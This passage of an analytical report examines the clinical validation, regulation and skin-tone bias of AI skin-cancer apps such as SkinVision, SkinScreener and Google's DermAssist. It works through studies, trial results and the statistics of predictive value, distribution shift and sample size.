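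In a Dutch press release, SkinVision advertised a 95.1% chance of a correct risk assessment for skin cancer and contrasted it with 60% for the average family doctor. This misdescribes the result, because 95.1% is only the app's sensitivity. In the same study, the app wrongly flagged more than one in five harmless lesions, and most of the marks people photograph are harmless.

### Later tests in clinics

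A team at Erasmus MC, a university hospital in Rotterdam, tested the app on new patients in 2020. *Validation of a Market-Approved Artificial Intelligence Mobile Health App* (Sangers and colleagues, 2022) reports that the team recruited 372 people at several centres, each with at least one suspicious lesion, and ran the app on each lesion before the laboratory result came back. Across 785 lesions, the app's sensitivity was 86.9% and its specificity 70.4%, both lower than in SkinVision's own study. SkinVision funded the Erasmus MC study through an unrestricted grant, which might be expected to push results upwards, but had no part in the design, analysis or writing.

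The team added 367 plainly benign lesions as controls. The app cleared 80.1% of these, but only 45.5% of the suspicious lesions that turned out to be harmless. The overall specificity of 70.4% combines both groups, so more controls would have raised it. The app also detected a higher share of the cancers and precursors on iPhones (91.0%) than on Android phones (83.0%). These results don't show how the app performs at home, since the patients were at a clinic and their median age was 71.

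Jahn, Navarini and colleagues (2022), in *Over-Detection of Melanoma-Suspect Lesions by a CE-Certified Smartphone App*, tested SkinVision on many more lesions but very few melanomas. In the first half of 2021, they examined 1,204 pigmented lesions on 114 patients in Basel who had all had a melanoma or were at high risk of one. Staff took the pictures with an iPhone. The app rated 224 lesions as high risk, while dermatologists considered nine suspicious.

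Surgeons removed 61 lesions, six of which were melanomas. The app had flagged five of the six, as had the dermatologists, but it correctly cleared only 60% of the other 55, compared with 93% for the dermatologists. The app's 60% specificity is a more reliable figure than its sensitivity. Five out of six is a sensitivity of 83%, but with so few melanomas the true figure could be anywhere from about 36% to nearly 100%.

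Jahn and colleagues also report a sensitivity of 41%, but this figure mostly measures how often SkinVision disagreed with other software. Most lesions had no histology, so the researchers used a second reference standard, which counted a lesion as benign only if a dermatologist and two computerised body-scanning systems all cleared it. The two systems flagged 47 and 39 lesions, whereas only six melanomas were confirmed.

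The false alarms are harder to dismiss. The paper's estimate of 259 removals for each melanoma found is too high, because the paper multiplied another study's figure for dermatologists by 27. The Basel data had 224 high-risk ratings and five confirmed melanomas, or about 45 ratings per melanoma. If doctors acted on every rating, that would still mean a lot of unnecessary surgery.

### Accuracy with users' own photographs

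SkinScreener, an app from the Austrian company medaia, is one of the few to have been tested on both clinic photographs and users' own. Kränke, Tripolt-Droschl and colleagues (2023) tested its algorithms at a hospital in Graz, on patients who had come for a skin examination or to have a lesion removed. They reported a sensitivity of 96.4% and a specificity of 94.9% in *New AI-algorithms on smartphones to detect skin cancer in a clinical setting*.

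In *Assessment of a Smartphone-Based Neural Network Application for the Risk Assessment*, Kränke, Efferl and colleagues (2025) then used 1,428 photographs that customers had taken with their own phones in summer 2021. Sensitivity fell to 76.9% and specificity to 80.9%.

Poor photographs probably explain part of the drop, but the second study also used a weaker reference standard. It had no histology, so three dermatologists judged the same photographs as the app, and their majority view counted as correct. If a blurred photograph misled the dermatologists, a correct rating from the app could be counted as wrong. A senior dermatologist later reviewed 71 lesions that the app had rated low risk and the panel had not, and agreed with the app on 22. However, that reviewer could see the app's ratings, so the review was not independent of the app.

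Other features of the study favoured the app. The team excluded out-of-focus pictures and pictures of hairy skin, skin folds and the two darkest Fitzpatrick skin types. The second author, who worked for medaia during the study, removed 139 pictures by hand. The paper concludes that such apps are "reliable for use by non-professionals". This conclusion is generous, because the app gave the all-clear to almost a quarter of the lesions that dermatologists considered suspicious.

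### What happened when insurers paid for the app

Accuracy studies don't measure how people act on the results. In 2019, the Dutch health insurer CZ offered SkinVision free to 2.2 million adults, and about 1% of them completed at least one successful check. *An artificial intelligence based app for skin cancer detection* (Smak Gregoor, Sangers and colleagues, 2023) compared the insurance claims of 18,960 users with those of 56,880 similar people who had not used the app.

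For every 1,000 people, about 14 more users than non-users had a claim for a cancer or precursor, and about 42 more had a claim for a harmless growth. Each additional cancer or precursor cost €2,567, including treatment. But people who worry about their skin are more likely to download such an app and to see a doctor. Even users whose results were all "low risk" had claims for harmless growths about twice as often as comparable non-users, so the app's warnings can't explain the whole difference.

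Only a randomized trial can separate the effect of the app from the effect of worry. The same Rotterdam department ran one, called SPOT, with another insurer, DSW. The trial's preprint, *The impact of a SmartPhone applicatiOn for skin cancer risk assessmenT*, lists DSW and SkinVision as funders. Of about 226,000 adults invited, 19,009 took part. Three-fifths of the participants got free access to the app for a year.

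| | Claims study: users | Claims study: non-users | Trial: offered app | Trial: not offered app |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin cancer | 4.1% | 3.1% | 2.7% | 2.3% |
| Harmless growths | 5.9% | 1.7% | 3.9% | 2.6% |
| Mean cost per person | €65 | €43 | €63 | €47 |

In the trial, claims for harmless growths rose by half, whereas in the claims study they were more than three times as common among users. Much of the gap is probably because people who were already worried were more likely to use the app. Some of it may be because the trial counted everyone who had been offered the app, whether or not they used it.

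The difference in skin cancer diagnoses could easily be due to chance. The trial's results are compatible with slightly fewer diagnoses among people offered the app, but also with eight more per 1,000. MDedge's *AI Skin Cancer Apps*, reporting from a 2026 congress, gives melanoma rates of 0.26% with the app and 0.31% without. That is roughly 30 people with the app and 24 in the smaller group without it, too few to show much about melanoma, the cancer that matters most.

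Marlies Wakkee, who led the trial, had expected more diagnoses among people with the app and was "flabbergasted" by the result. Wakkee suspects that the control group was unusually alert, because its members knew what the study was about and had been told to see their family doctor about any lesion that worried them. Participants were almost three times as likely to have a cancer or precursor diagnosed as people who ignored the invitation to join. An app adds little for people who would see a doctor anyway. It might do more for those who wouldn't, but they may also be the least likely to join a trial. Both groups received the app in a second phase with longer follow-up.

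Neither study measured the algorithm on its own. In the claims study, dermatologists checked every photograph within 48 hours. They lowered a third of the high-risk ratings and raised 1,277 low-risk ratings to high. An app without these checks would presumably have sent more people to the doctor needlessly and missed more cancers.

The claims also give little reason to treat a "low risk" rating as assurance that a user has no skin cancer or precursor. Among users who received only low-risk ratings, 4.3% had a claim for a cancer or precursor that year, compared with 4.0% of similar non-users. Some of those claims must have concerned lesions that the users never photographed, so not every claim reflects a mistake by the app. But people may well act on the rating. In a pilot study that Wakkee described, half of the 50 patients who wanted to see their doctor about a lesion said they would stay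 at home after a low-risk rating.

### Whether self-declaration is to blame

Freeman and colleagues concluded that the CE marking process did not protect the public adequately, and Jahn and colleagues doubted that class I was suitable for SkinVision. The order of events supports both judgements. CZ offered a self-declared app to 2.2 million adults one year before the Rotterdam team began its clinic study and two years before the randomised trial. TeleSkin could sell skinScan without any published study. It may have had good unpublished data, but no outside body had to review them.

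For the American market, SkinVision has announced a pivotal trial with the Mayo Clinic, the kind of study companies run to support an application for approval. SkinVision also describes the app more cautiously there, as giving an "informational indication" that a spot may need a professional's attention.

Stricter rules don't keep untested apps out of American app stores, though. Wongvibulsin, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Current state of dermatology mobile applications with artificial intelligence features*, searched the Apple and Android stores in late 2023 and found 41 apps in English, none with FDA approval. According to Munz (2024), in *Concerns About AI-Based Dermatologic Mobile Apps*, 14 were mainly for detecting skin cancer and ten claimed to diagnose conditions. Only five came with peer-reviewed publications, and 24 gave no information about their training or testing data. Some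 of the 41 only tracked moles or gave advice about the sun and may not have needed approval, but a requirement for outside review does little if companies can ignore it and still reach customers.

The survey didn't measure accuracy, and an app without a publication could still work well. In an earlier test, dermatologists at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York downloaded every melanoma app they could find and reported an average accuracy of 59% in 2022. The medical review *Imaging in Cutaneous Melanoma* still concluded in July 2026 that the evidence doesn't support using phone apps on their own to diagnose melanoma.

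None of these studies compares self-declared apps with apps that a notified body has checked. SkinScreener went through outside review and has a class IIa certificate under the MDR, and its sensitivity on users' photographs was ten percentage points lower than SkinVision's was in the Rotterdam clinic study. The lesions, photographers and reference standards all differed, so this gap doesn't show that inspected apps are worse. For a fair comparison, the same users would need to photograph the same lesions with both kinds of app, and every lesion would need to be checked by histology or a later examination.

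Poor results for a self-declared app don't prove that a notified body would have rejected it. An app has to achieve only its stated purpose, so a sensitivity of 80% might satisfy an assessor if the company promised no more than to encourage people to have their skin checked.

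## Accuracy on light and dark skin

Most of the clinic tests of SkinVision and SkinScreener took place in the Netherlands, Germany, Switzerland and Austria, where most people with skin cancer have light skin. An app could therefore miss many cancers on dark skin with little effect on the published figures. If 5% of the cancers in a study are on dark skin, an app that flags 85% of the cancers on light skin and only 30% of those on dark skin still has an overall sensitivity of 82%. Skin cancer is rarer in people with dark skin, but doctors tend to diagnose it later and it is more often fatal, so false reassurance may harm them more.

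### The Diverse Dermatology Images study

To measure the difference, researchers need photographs of laboratory-diagnosed cancers on dark skin, and before 2022 no public collection had any. Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues (2022) assembled such a collection, Diverse Dermatology Images, from the records of Stanford's clinics and described it in *Disparities in Dermatology AI Performance on a Diverse, Curated Clinical Image Set*. It contains 656 photographs of lesions that doctors had biopsied between 2010 and 2020. Clinic staff took the photographs from about 15 centimetres away, usually with a smartphone. Two dermatologists determined each patient's Fitzpatrick skin type from visit notes as well as photographs, which is more reliable than judging it from a photograph alone.

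The team wanted the light-skin and dark-skin groups to be as similar as possible apart from skin type. For each lesion on a patient of type V or VI, they looked for a lesion with the same diagnosis on a patient of type I or II. The two patients had to be of the same sex, within ten years of each other in age, and diagnosed within three years of each other, so that the phone cameras were comparable. If no such match existed, the team accepted a similar diagnosis. This produced 208 images of types I–II, 49 of them cancers, and 207 images of types V–VI, 48 of them cancers. The other 241 images show types III–IV, which the team did not match.

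They then ran three algorithms on the images, all research models rather than the CE-marked apps. ModelDerm was available online. The team trained DeepDerm on much the same data as a well-known earlier system, and trained a third model on HAM10000, a public collection of about 10,000 images. For each model, the team kept the threshold that had worked best on its original test data, because a company selling an app would also have to fix its threshold in advance.

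On their original test images, the three models had AUCs of 0.88 to 0.94. On the new collection, the AUCs fell to between 0.56 and 0.67, and all three models did worse on dark skin than on light. The last row of the table gives the majority vote of three dermatologists who judged the photographs.

| | AUC, types I–II | AUC, types V–VI | Sensitivity, I–II | Sensitivity, V–VI | Specificity, I–II | Specificity, V–VI |
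|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelDerm | 0.64 | 0.55 | 41% | 12% | 75% | 89% |
| DeepDerm | 0.61 | 0.50 | 69% | 23% | 38% | 68% |
| HAM10000 model | 0.72 | 0.57 | 2% | 6% | 99% | 99% |
| Dermatologists | 0.75 | 0.62 | 84% | 40% | 60% | 79% |

DeepDerm flagged 34 of the 49 cancers on light skin but only 11 of the 48 (23%) on dark skin. It also flagged 32% of the harmless lesions on dark skin, so its warnings there did not help identify cancer. ModelDerm flagged 20 of the cancers on light skin and 6 of those on dark skin. Both models' gaps between light and dark skin are very unlikely to be due to chance.

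The HAM10000 model flagged only four of the 97 cancers in the two groups, though it ranked lesions better than the other two models. It was trained on dermoscopic images, which doctors take through a lighted magnifier held against the skin, so its threshold probably didn't suit ordinary photographs.

One weakness of the comparison is that it matched the light-skin and dark-skin groups on the ratio of cancers to harmless lesions, but not on the kinds of cancer. Common types, such as melanoma and basal cell carcinoma, made up 42 of the 49 cancers on light skin but only 16 of the 48 on dark skin. The other 32 were rarer diseases that appeared seldom or never in the models' training data.

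Daneshjou and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis on common conditions alone. ModelDerm's gap in AUC disappeared (0.68 on light skin, 0.70 on dark). The HAM10000 model still did worse on dark skin (0.75 on light, 0.62 on dark), and DeepDerm still flagged 30 of 42 cancers on light skin but only five of 16 on dark skin. Skin tone seems to matter for some models even when the diseases are comparable, but 16 cancers are too few to show how much. Kunwor, Poudel and colleagues (2026), in *Disease Burden over Skin Tone*, argue that the mix of conditions matters more than skin tone.

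The dermatologists identified 41 of the 49 cancers on light skin and 19 of the 48 on dark skin. The paper's table gives these rates as 84% and 40%. Its text gives 72% and 59%, but the p-value printed beside those figures fits the table. The dermatologists had only a photograph, without the patient's history or a chance to examine the lesion, so the results show how reliable their labels are when a developer asks them to sort photographs, not how well they work in a clinic.

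### Further training on diverse images

Daneshjou and colleagues then tried to remove the gap. They trained DeepDerm and the HAM10000 model further on 60% of the new images, used 20% to choose the best version and tested that version on the remaining 20%. They repeated this 20 times with different random splits. They couldn't retrain ModelDerm, because they had access only to its answers.

After further training on about 390 new photographs, DeepDerm's average AUC rose to 0.72 on skin types I–II and 0.74 on types V–VI, and the HAM10000 model's rose to 0.74 and 0.77. Both models now scored higher on dark skin than the dermatologists, who scored 0.62. The team had also tried three training methods designed to make a model equally accurate across groups, using only DeepDerm's original images, but none narrowed the gap between light and dark skin.

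This result is encouraging, but it comes from one hospital's photographs. The test images came from the same clinics as the new training images, and each test set contained only about ten cancers on dark skin. The paper reports AUCs for the retrained models but no sensitivities, so it's unclear how many cancers they would have missed at a fixed threshold. An AUC of 0.74 is also well below the models' original figures.

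### Later tests

Later research has mostly found the same thing, but with less certainty than its summaries suggest. Tjiu and Lu (2025), in *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis*, pooled 18 studies published up to October 2025. Six reported results by skin tone, and the pooled AUC was 0.89 for skin types I–III and 0.82 for types IV–VI.

If a study didn't give Fitzpatrick types, the reviewers accepted descriptions such as "dark skin" or inferred the type from the country. For example, they assigned Taiwan types III–IV, which fall on both sides of their dividing line. Putting type IV in the darker group may also hide a larger gap for types V and VI.

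The same review gives an AUC of 0.90 in specialist clinics and 0.81 for smartphone use, a difference slightly larger than the one between skin tones. The review does not separate the two effects, so if more of the dark-skin images came from phones, some of the apparent effect of skin tone would be due to the photographs.

Shah and Agarwal (2026), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Applications on a Diverse Skin Image Set*, tested four products that people can download: ChatGPT and the skin apps Rash Detector, Rash ID and Skin Scanner Dermatology & Acne. They used 102 of the Stanford images, half of them cancers. Across the four products, sensitivity was 43% for skin types I–II, 56% for types III–IV and 41% for types V–VI. Sensitivity was poor in every group, and the differences between groups were not statistically significant (p = 0.167).

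With 17 cancers per group, the test could easily have missed a real difference, so it doesn't show that the apps are equally accurate on all skin tones. Its table also lists Rash Detector's specificity on types I–II as 0.100, which should be 1.00. The app cleared 42 harmless lesions in total, 25 of them in the other two groups, so it must have cleared all 17 on light skin. It flagged only three of the 17 cancers on light skin, which means it cleared nearly every lesion in that group.

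Shah and Agarwal also built a custom version of ChatGPT with the other 554 Stanford images and saw no improvement. This probably doesn't contradict the earlier success with further training, because Daneshjou and colleagues adjusted the models' parameters, whereas a custom version of ChatGPT normally retrieves information from the files a user supplies. Shah and Agarwal tested GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, so their result is a poor guide to how well current chatbots give health advice.

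Results from other small studies vary widely. *Exploring the Diagnostic Capability of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology* (Dowie, 2025) reviewed eight of them. In one, GPT-4o recognised every melanoma on skin types I–II but only 43% of those on types V–VI. The margins of error imply that there were about five melanomas in the first group and seven in the second. In another, an AI model from the company Triage reached 86.5% accuracy on types IV–VI, but only 11% of the images showed cancers and there was no light-skin group for comparison.

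According to *Using artificial intelligence on dermatology conditions in Uganda*, First Derm's consumer app, Skin Image Search, correctly diagnosed 21 of 123 cases on type VI skin, or 17%. Dowie compares this with 69.9% on light skin, but that figure came from the app's own training results. Shah and Agarwal cite a separate test of the app by a Swedish team, which found 22.8% accuracy. Most of the fall from 69.9% to 17% may therefore have little to do with skin tone. In Uganda, the app also correctly diagnosed 80% of the dermatitis cases but none of the fungal infections, which were the most common problem there.

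Models trained on HAM10000 did much better in a test in Bogotá that used dermoscopic images, the kind they had learned from. *Predictive Representativity* (2025) reports that one of them flagged 88.6% of cancers on lighter skin and 78.9% on darker skin, a difference that could be due to chance. The share of its warnings that were correct fell much further, from 89.7% to 48.4%, so about half of its warnings on darker skin were false alarms. That share also depends on how common cancer is in each group, so it doesn't measure skin-tone bias alone.

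### Too few images of dark skin

Developers have far fewer photographs of dark skin than of light skin to train on. *A Global Atlas of Digital Dermatology to Map Innovation and Disparities* (Gröger, Lionetti and colleagues, 2026) combines 29 public collections into a set of 1.1 million images. Skin types V and VI, the two darkest, make up 5.8% of the images but an estimated 43.8% of visits to dermatologists worldwide. The 5.8% is also an estimate, because very few images came with a skin type and a model estimated it for the rest. Five dermatologists checked 150 cases and agreed with the model more often than with one another.

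Images of cancers on dark skin are even scarcer. *A Generative AI Approach for Reducing Skin Tone Bias* (2026) classifies 7.94% of 17,728 images from ISIC, an archive that many developers use, as skin type V or VI. It counts 215 melanomas on type VI skin but only eight on type V, which is hard to believe. The study calculated skin tone from the colours in each picture, and a large dark melanoma or a shadow can make the surrounding skin seem darker than it is. The real number of melanomas on dark skin may therefore be much lower than 223.

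This shortage affects accuracy because training usually reduces the average error over all the images. If 6% of them show dark skin, a model that gets all of those wrong can still be right on the other 94%. A small improvement on light skin can therefore reduce the average error more than a larger improvement on dark skin. The model also has few examples from which to learn how cancer looks on dark skin, where melanoma more often appears on the palms or soles or under the nails.

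The shortage exists partly because melanoma is rare in people with dark skin. The United States has about one dark-skinned melanoma patient for every 30 light-skinned ones, according to *The selective deployment of AI in healthcare* (Vandersluis and Savulescu, 2024). Gröger and colleagues found that new public data keep widening the range of diagnoses on light skin but have hardly changed the range on types V and VI.

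Training a model on equal numbers of images of light and dark skin may not make it equally accurate on both. Dowie describes an experiment in which a model trained on equal proportions recognised 60% of melanomas on light skin and 53% on dark skin. A dark lesion stands out less against dark skin, so a model may need more examples on dark skin to learn the lesion's outline.

### Unreliable labels and badly placed thresholds

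More photographs help only if their labels are right, because a model that learns wrong labels will repeat the mistakes. Developers often rely on labels from dermatologists who have seen only the picture. A developer who labelled the Stanford images by the three dermatologists' majority vote would have marked 29 of the 48 cancers on dark skin as harmless, compared with eight of the 49 on light skin.

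A test that uses the same kind of label would then count the mistakes as correct. The study of SkinScreener on customers' photographs used such labels, as did many of the studies that Tjiu and Lu pooled. If dermatologists overlook more cancers on dark skin, such tests can make an app look fairer than it is. The Stanford study avoided this by using only lesions with a laboratory result.

The threshold can create a gap in sensitivity between light and dark skin even when a model ranks lesions equally well in both groups. On common conditions, ModelDerm's AUC was almost the same for light and dark skin, but its sensitivity was 45% on light skin and 25% on dark skin, while its specificity rose from 77% to 88%. The most likely explanation is that the model gave lower scores to both cancers and harmless lesions on dark skin. A threshold that suits light skin then labels more of both as harmless.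 The dermatologists showed the same pattern on these conditions, with nearly equal AUCs but sensitivities of 93% on light skin and 62% on dark skin.

In principle, a developer can fix this with a lower threshold for dark skin. The app would need the user's skin type, and the developer would need enough confirmed cancers on dark skin to choose the threshold sensibly. The Stanford collection has 16 cancers of the common kinds on dark skin. A new threshold wouldn't help a model like DeepDerm, which ranked lesions on dark skin no better than chance.

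### Google's DermAssist

Google's DermAssist shows how a product could get a CE mark with almost no data on the darkest skin. The user took three photographs of a skin, hair or nail problem and answered some questions, and the tool listed possible matches from 288 conditions. Google announced in *Using AI to help find answers to common skin conditions* (2021) that the tool had a CE mark as a class I device. The announcement came in May, the month the MDR replaced the old directive. As Vandersluis and Savulescu point out, Google had certified the tool itself, so no notified body had to look at the training data.

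Google wrote that the tool was "not intended to provide a diagnosis" and that its model accounted for skin types ranging from pale skin that never tans to "brown skin that rarely burns". That range roughly matches types I to V on the scale. Type VI is usually described as skin that never burns.

The published research behind the tool had the same gap. Liu, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *A deep learning system for differential diagnosis of skin diseases*, trained a model to recognise 26 conditions in cases from an American teledermatology service, where doctors diagnose from photographs. The model's first diagnosis was correct in 71% of the test cases, and the correct diagnosis was among its first three in 93%. To check for bias, the team compared accuracy across skin types II to IV only, because each of the other types made up less than 5% of the data. For the three types compared, the first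 diagnosis was correct in 69–72% of cases.

Vandersluis and Savulescu report that type VI skin accounted for 46 of 16,530 training cases and one of 4,146 test cases. The model had to recognise 26 conditions, so it can't have been trained on more than one or two type VI cases for many of them, and its accuracy on type VI skin can't be measured from one test case. Panels of dermatologists supplied most of the labels. Daneshjou, Kovarik and Ko (2021), in *Towards Realization of Augmented Intelligence in Dermatology*, note that biopsies confirmed only 52 cancers, six of them melanomas, in the cases used to compare the model with clinicians.

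The product differed from the research model. Google said it had developed the tool with about 65,000 images and case records of diagnosed conditions, as well as millions of other pictures of skin problems, "all across different demographics". Its announcement gave no breakdown by skin type and no accuracy figures for dark skin, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the additional data had solved the problem.

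Vandersluis and Savulescu write that Google released the app to patients in Europe in 2021, but Google's announcement had mentioned only a pilot that it hoped to start later that year. In June 2023, Tech Brew (2023) reported that the tool was undergoing further testing and was not available in the United States. Google's *Transforming healthcare with AI* now describes DermAssist as "no longer in development" and gives no reason. Vandersluis and Savulescu found no public data on the app's performance in use and no prospective trial of it.

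Google offers a visual search for skin conditions in its Lens tool, which it describes as unrelated to DermAssist and not a medical analysis. A user photographs a rash and sees similar pictures from the web. The tool may avoid medical device law because Google claims less for it, but skin tone still matters. *Research into how AI can help users understand skin conditions* (Sayres and Liu, 2026) describes Google's later research on tools for the public, in which 110 people used an app on their own skin problems and relied heavily on matching what they saw to textbook pictures. If the pictures show only light skin, a user with dark skin may reject the right answer even when the model has found it.

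Vandersluis and Savulescu use DermAssist to ask whether a company whose model works only for some groups should delay the product for everyone, release it to everyone or release it only to those groups. They favour the last option if the app would do people with dark skin more harm than good, provided the company tells them why they are excluded and works urgently to collect the missing data. They argue that delay would lead to deaths among light-skinned patients without helping anyone else.

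One objection is that this gives a new medical service first to people who already have better access to care. Vandersluis and Savulescu accept that past injustice may be one reason the data are missing, but argue that an inaccurate app does nothing to repair that injustice. Their argument is convincing for an app known to be harmful, but less so when, as they note, a company with Google's money could have collected the data before launch. The argument also assumes that the company has measured accuracy in each group.

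### Apps on sale

For most apps on sale, nobody outside the company can know whether that has happened. A task force of the European Academy of Dermatology and Venereology reviewed 420 dermatology apps. Dermatology Times reports that 60% were for the general public and only 20% had any link to published medical research. Even a published study may not help, because it may not describe the patients' skin types. Dowie cites a review of 232 studies on AI and skin cancer in which only 1.3% did.

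The test of SkinScreener on customers' photographs left out skin types V and VI. SkinVision has more published tests than most of its rivals, but an overall figure from clinics in Rotterdam or Basel can't show how many cancers it misses on dark skin. The app might do as badly as DeepDerm did, or it might work equally well on light and dark skin. The Stanford results are a good reason to ask the company for figures by skin type, but they aren't evidence about SkinVision.

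Those figures would be expensive to produce. If an app's true sensitivity on dark skin is around 80%, measuring it to within ten percentage points takes about 60 confirmed cancers. At the American ratio, a study that enrolled melanoma patients as they arrived would enroll about 1,800 with light skin before it reached 60 with dark skin. Researchers would do better to recruit at hospitals that treat many dark-skinned patients, or to search old records as the Stanford team did. A company that declares its own conformity has little commercial reason to pay for either.

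## Why one accuracy figure cannot describe a learned system

Even separate figures for light and dark skin would not fully describe a skin-checking app. Its measured performance also depends on how common cancer is among users, which groups the cancers occur in, and what other skin conditions people photograph, so it can change even if the company doesn't update the classifier. These factors, together with the phones and settings people use, make up the deployment population. A study measures performance in one such population, and simple arithmetic shows how much the result can change in another.

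### How common cancer is

The positive predictive value is the share of flagged lesions that really are cancer. Someone who has just read "see a doctor" wants to know this number, and sensitivity and specificity don't supply it by themselves. Suppose a share *r* of all photographed lesions are cancers. The app correctly flags a share of all lesions equal to sensitivity × *r*, and wrongly flags a share equal to (1 − specificity) × (1 − *r*). The positive predictive value is the correct flags divided by all flags:

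PPV = (sensitivity × *r*) / (sensitivity × *r* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *r*))

Freeman and colleagues report figures for SkinVision that can go into this formula. A revised version of the app detected melanoma with a sensitivity of 88% and a specificity of 79% on 144 pigmented lesions from a German clinic, 26 (18%) of which were melanomas. These percentages imply that the app flagged 23 melanomas and 25 harmless lesions, so 23 of its 48 warnings (48%) were correct.

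Melanoma is much rarer outside such a clinic. Freeman and colleagues used a rate of 3% in their example. A rate of 0.3% may be closer to everyday use, since even the high-risk patients in the Basel study had six confirmed melanomas among 1,204 lesions, or 0.5%. The table applies the same sensitivity and specificity to 10,000 lesions at each rate.

| Melanoma rate | Melanomas flagged | Melanomas missed | False alarms | Positive predictive value |
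|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18% | 1,584 | 216 | 1,722 | 48% |
| 3% | 264 | 36 | 2,037 | 11% |
| 0.3% | 26 | 4 | 2,094 | 1% |

About half of the app's warnings are correct when 18% of the photographs show melanoma, but only about one in 80 is correct when 0.3% do. The "low risk" results are correct more often as melanoma becomes rarer, and at 0.3% more than 99.9% of them are correct. This is not evidence that the app works, because an app that answered "low risk" to every photograph would be correct 99.7% of the time.

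At a melanoma rate of 0.5%, the formula predicts that 2.1% of warnings will be right. In the Basel study, Jahn and colleagues found five melanomas among 224 high-risk ratings, or 2.2%. The close match is partly luck, since there were only six melanomas in total, but the percentage is low mostly because melanoma was rare.

Smak Gregoor and colleagues point out that even a classifier with 90% specificity would have a low predictive value in the general population. At a melanoma rate of 0.3% and a sensitivity of 88%, only 2.6% of its warnings would be correct. For half to be correct, specificity would have to reach about 99.7%. In their study of Dutch insurance claims, 9.1% of users with a high-risk rating had a claim for a cancer or precursor within the year, compared with about 6% of similar people without the app. The 9.1% isn't a predictive value for melanoma, because it is a share of people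 rather than lesions and includes much milder disease.

### Why sensitivity and specificity change too

The table assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same wherever people use the app. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016) explain why they often don't in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*. Most diseases vary in severity, and a test makes most of its mistakes on cases close to its threshold. Melanomas seen in a specialist clinic are likely to be more developed, and so easier to recognise, than those people photograph at home. Harmless lesions seen in a clinic also tend to look more like cancer. In ordinary use, the app's sensitivity will therefore probably be lower and its specificity higher.

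A test's sensitivity and specificity can change with the group of people tested. In an invented example, researchers try a test for bacterial infection on hospital patients who have the infection and orthopaedic patients who don't, and find that its sensitivity and specificity are both 97%. If 10% of a family doctor's patients have the infection, a positive result should then be right 78% of the time. But in the general population, the test's sensitivity is 72% and its specificity 92%, so a positive result is right only half the time. Adjusting for the local disease rate corrects only part of the error, because the sensitivity and specificity have changed too.

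A manufacturer can't correct the remaining difference in accuracy between settings with a standard adjustment, because the direction of the difference varies. In *Variation in sensitivity and specificity of diverse diagnostic tests across health-care settings*, Vijfschagt, Burger and colleagues (2025) compared the accuracy of 13 tests in patients before and after referral to a specialist and found no universal pattern. A doctor's visual inspection for melanoma was more sensitive in patients who had not yet been referred, the opposite of what the theory predicts. This may be an artefact, because only three studies covered those patients and weak reference standards were more common among them. The result is still a reason to measure an app's accuracy among its intended users instead of estimating it from clinic results.

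### Types of distribution shift

Statisticians use the term "distribution shift" for a difference between the data used to develop a model and the data it processes in use. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) defines several types of shift, depending on which probabilities change. For a skin-checking app, those probabilities involve the photograph (*X*) and the diagnosis (*Y*).

In label shift, also called prevalence shift, how common each diagnosis is, P(*Y*), changes, but how each disease looks, P(*X* | *Y*), does not. The table above describes a pure label shift, in which sensitivity and specificity stay the same and only the predictive value changes.

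In conditional shift, P(*X* | *Y*) changes, so the same disease produces different pictures. This happens if users have earlier-stage melanomas, darker skin or worse cameras than the people in the test, and it can change sensitivity and specificity.

Concept shift means the right answer for a given picture changes. If pathologists adopt new criteria that class some borderline moles as melanoma, the classifier will still label them by the old criteria.

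The type of shift depends partly on how finely the developer labels the images. Suppose an app's users photograph more fungal infections than the people in its test did. If the model names each condition, this is a label shift. If it only sorts images into "cancer" and "harmless", this is a conditional shift, because the harmless category now contains a different mix of images, and the specificity may change. Corrections designed for label shift may then fail, even though each disease looks the same as before.

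### The mix of groups

Overall sensitivity is an average of each group's sensitivity, weighted by the group's share of the cancers:

overall sensitivity = *w*₁ × *s*₁ + *w*₂ × *s*₂ + …

In the matched-patient study by Daneshjou and colleagues, DeepDerm had a sensitivity of 0.69 on light skin and 0.23 on dark skin. If 95% of the cancers in a test are on light skin and 5% on dark skin, the overall sensitivity is 0.95 × 0.69 + 0.05 × 0.23, or 0.67. If the cancers are split equally, it is 0.46. A manufacturer could honestly report either figure for the same model at the same threshold.

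The weights are shares of cancers, which can differ greatly from shares of users. Suppose half of an app's users have dark skin and are one-twentieth as likely as the other half to photograph a cancer. About 95% of the cancers are then on light skin, so the overall sensitivity is still 0.67, even though the app detects fewer than one in four cancers for half its users. The overall figure would not reveal this problem whether the test sample perfectly represented these users or included almost nobody with dark skin.

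Overall specificity instead weights each group by its share of the harmless lesions. In the same example, each group has almost exactly half of them, so DeepDerm's specificities of 38% and 68% average 53%. A single pair of figures for the app would therefore combine a sensitivity that reflects mostly light skin with a specificity that reflects both groups about equally.

Some studies leave out a group entirely. Jahn and colleagues excluded people with skin types V and VI, so the Basel figures contain no information about them.

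### How many cancers a test needs

Separate figures for each group solve this problem only if each group includes enough cancers. If the true sensitivity is *s* and the test includes *n* cancers, the measured sensitivity has a standard error of √(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n*). About 95% of measurements fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true value. To get within a margin *m*, a study therefore needs roughly

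*n* = 1.96² × *s*(1 − *s*) / *m*²

Estimating a sensitivity of 80% to within ten percentage points, with 95% confidence, requires a sample of about 62 cancers (3.84 × 0.16 / 0.01). Estimating it to within five points requires about 246.

These numbers apply to each group separately. A manufacturer that wanted figures for light, medium and dark skin, on both iPhones and Android phones, would need 62 melanomas in each of six groups, or 372 in all. Finding 62 for one group takes about 2,100 photographed lesions if 3% are melanomas, and about 21,000 if 0.3% are. Each lesion also needs a reliable diagnosis.

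Showing that two groups differ can take even more cancers. If an app's true sensitivity is 80% in one group and 70% in another, a study needs about 290 cancers in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Very large gaps can be detected with fewer. With 48 cancers on dark skin, DeepDerm's sensitivity of 23% has a margin of error of about 12 points, which is small enough to distinguish it from 69%. But a study of that size could easily miss a ten-point gap, which would still matter a great deal to users.

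### Whether skin tone or condition mix causes the errors

Researchers disagree about how much of the drop in accuracy comes from skin tone and how much from the proportions of different skin conditions. The answer affects which images a developer should collect, because more photographs of dark skin won't help much if the model fails mainly on diseases missing from its training data.

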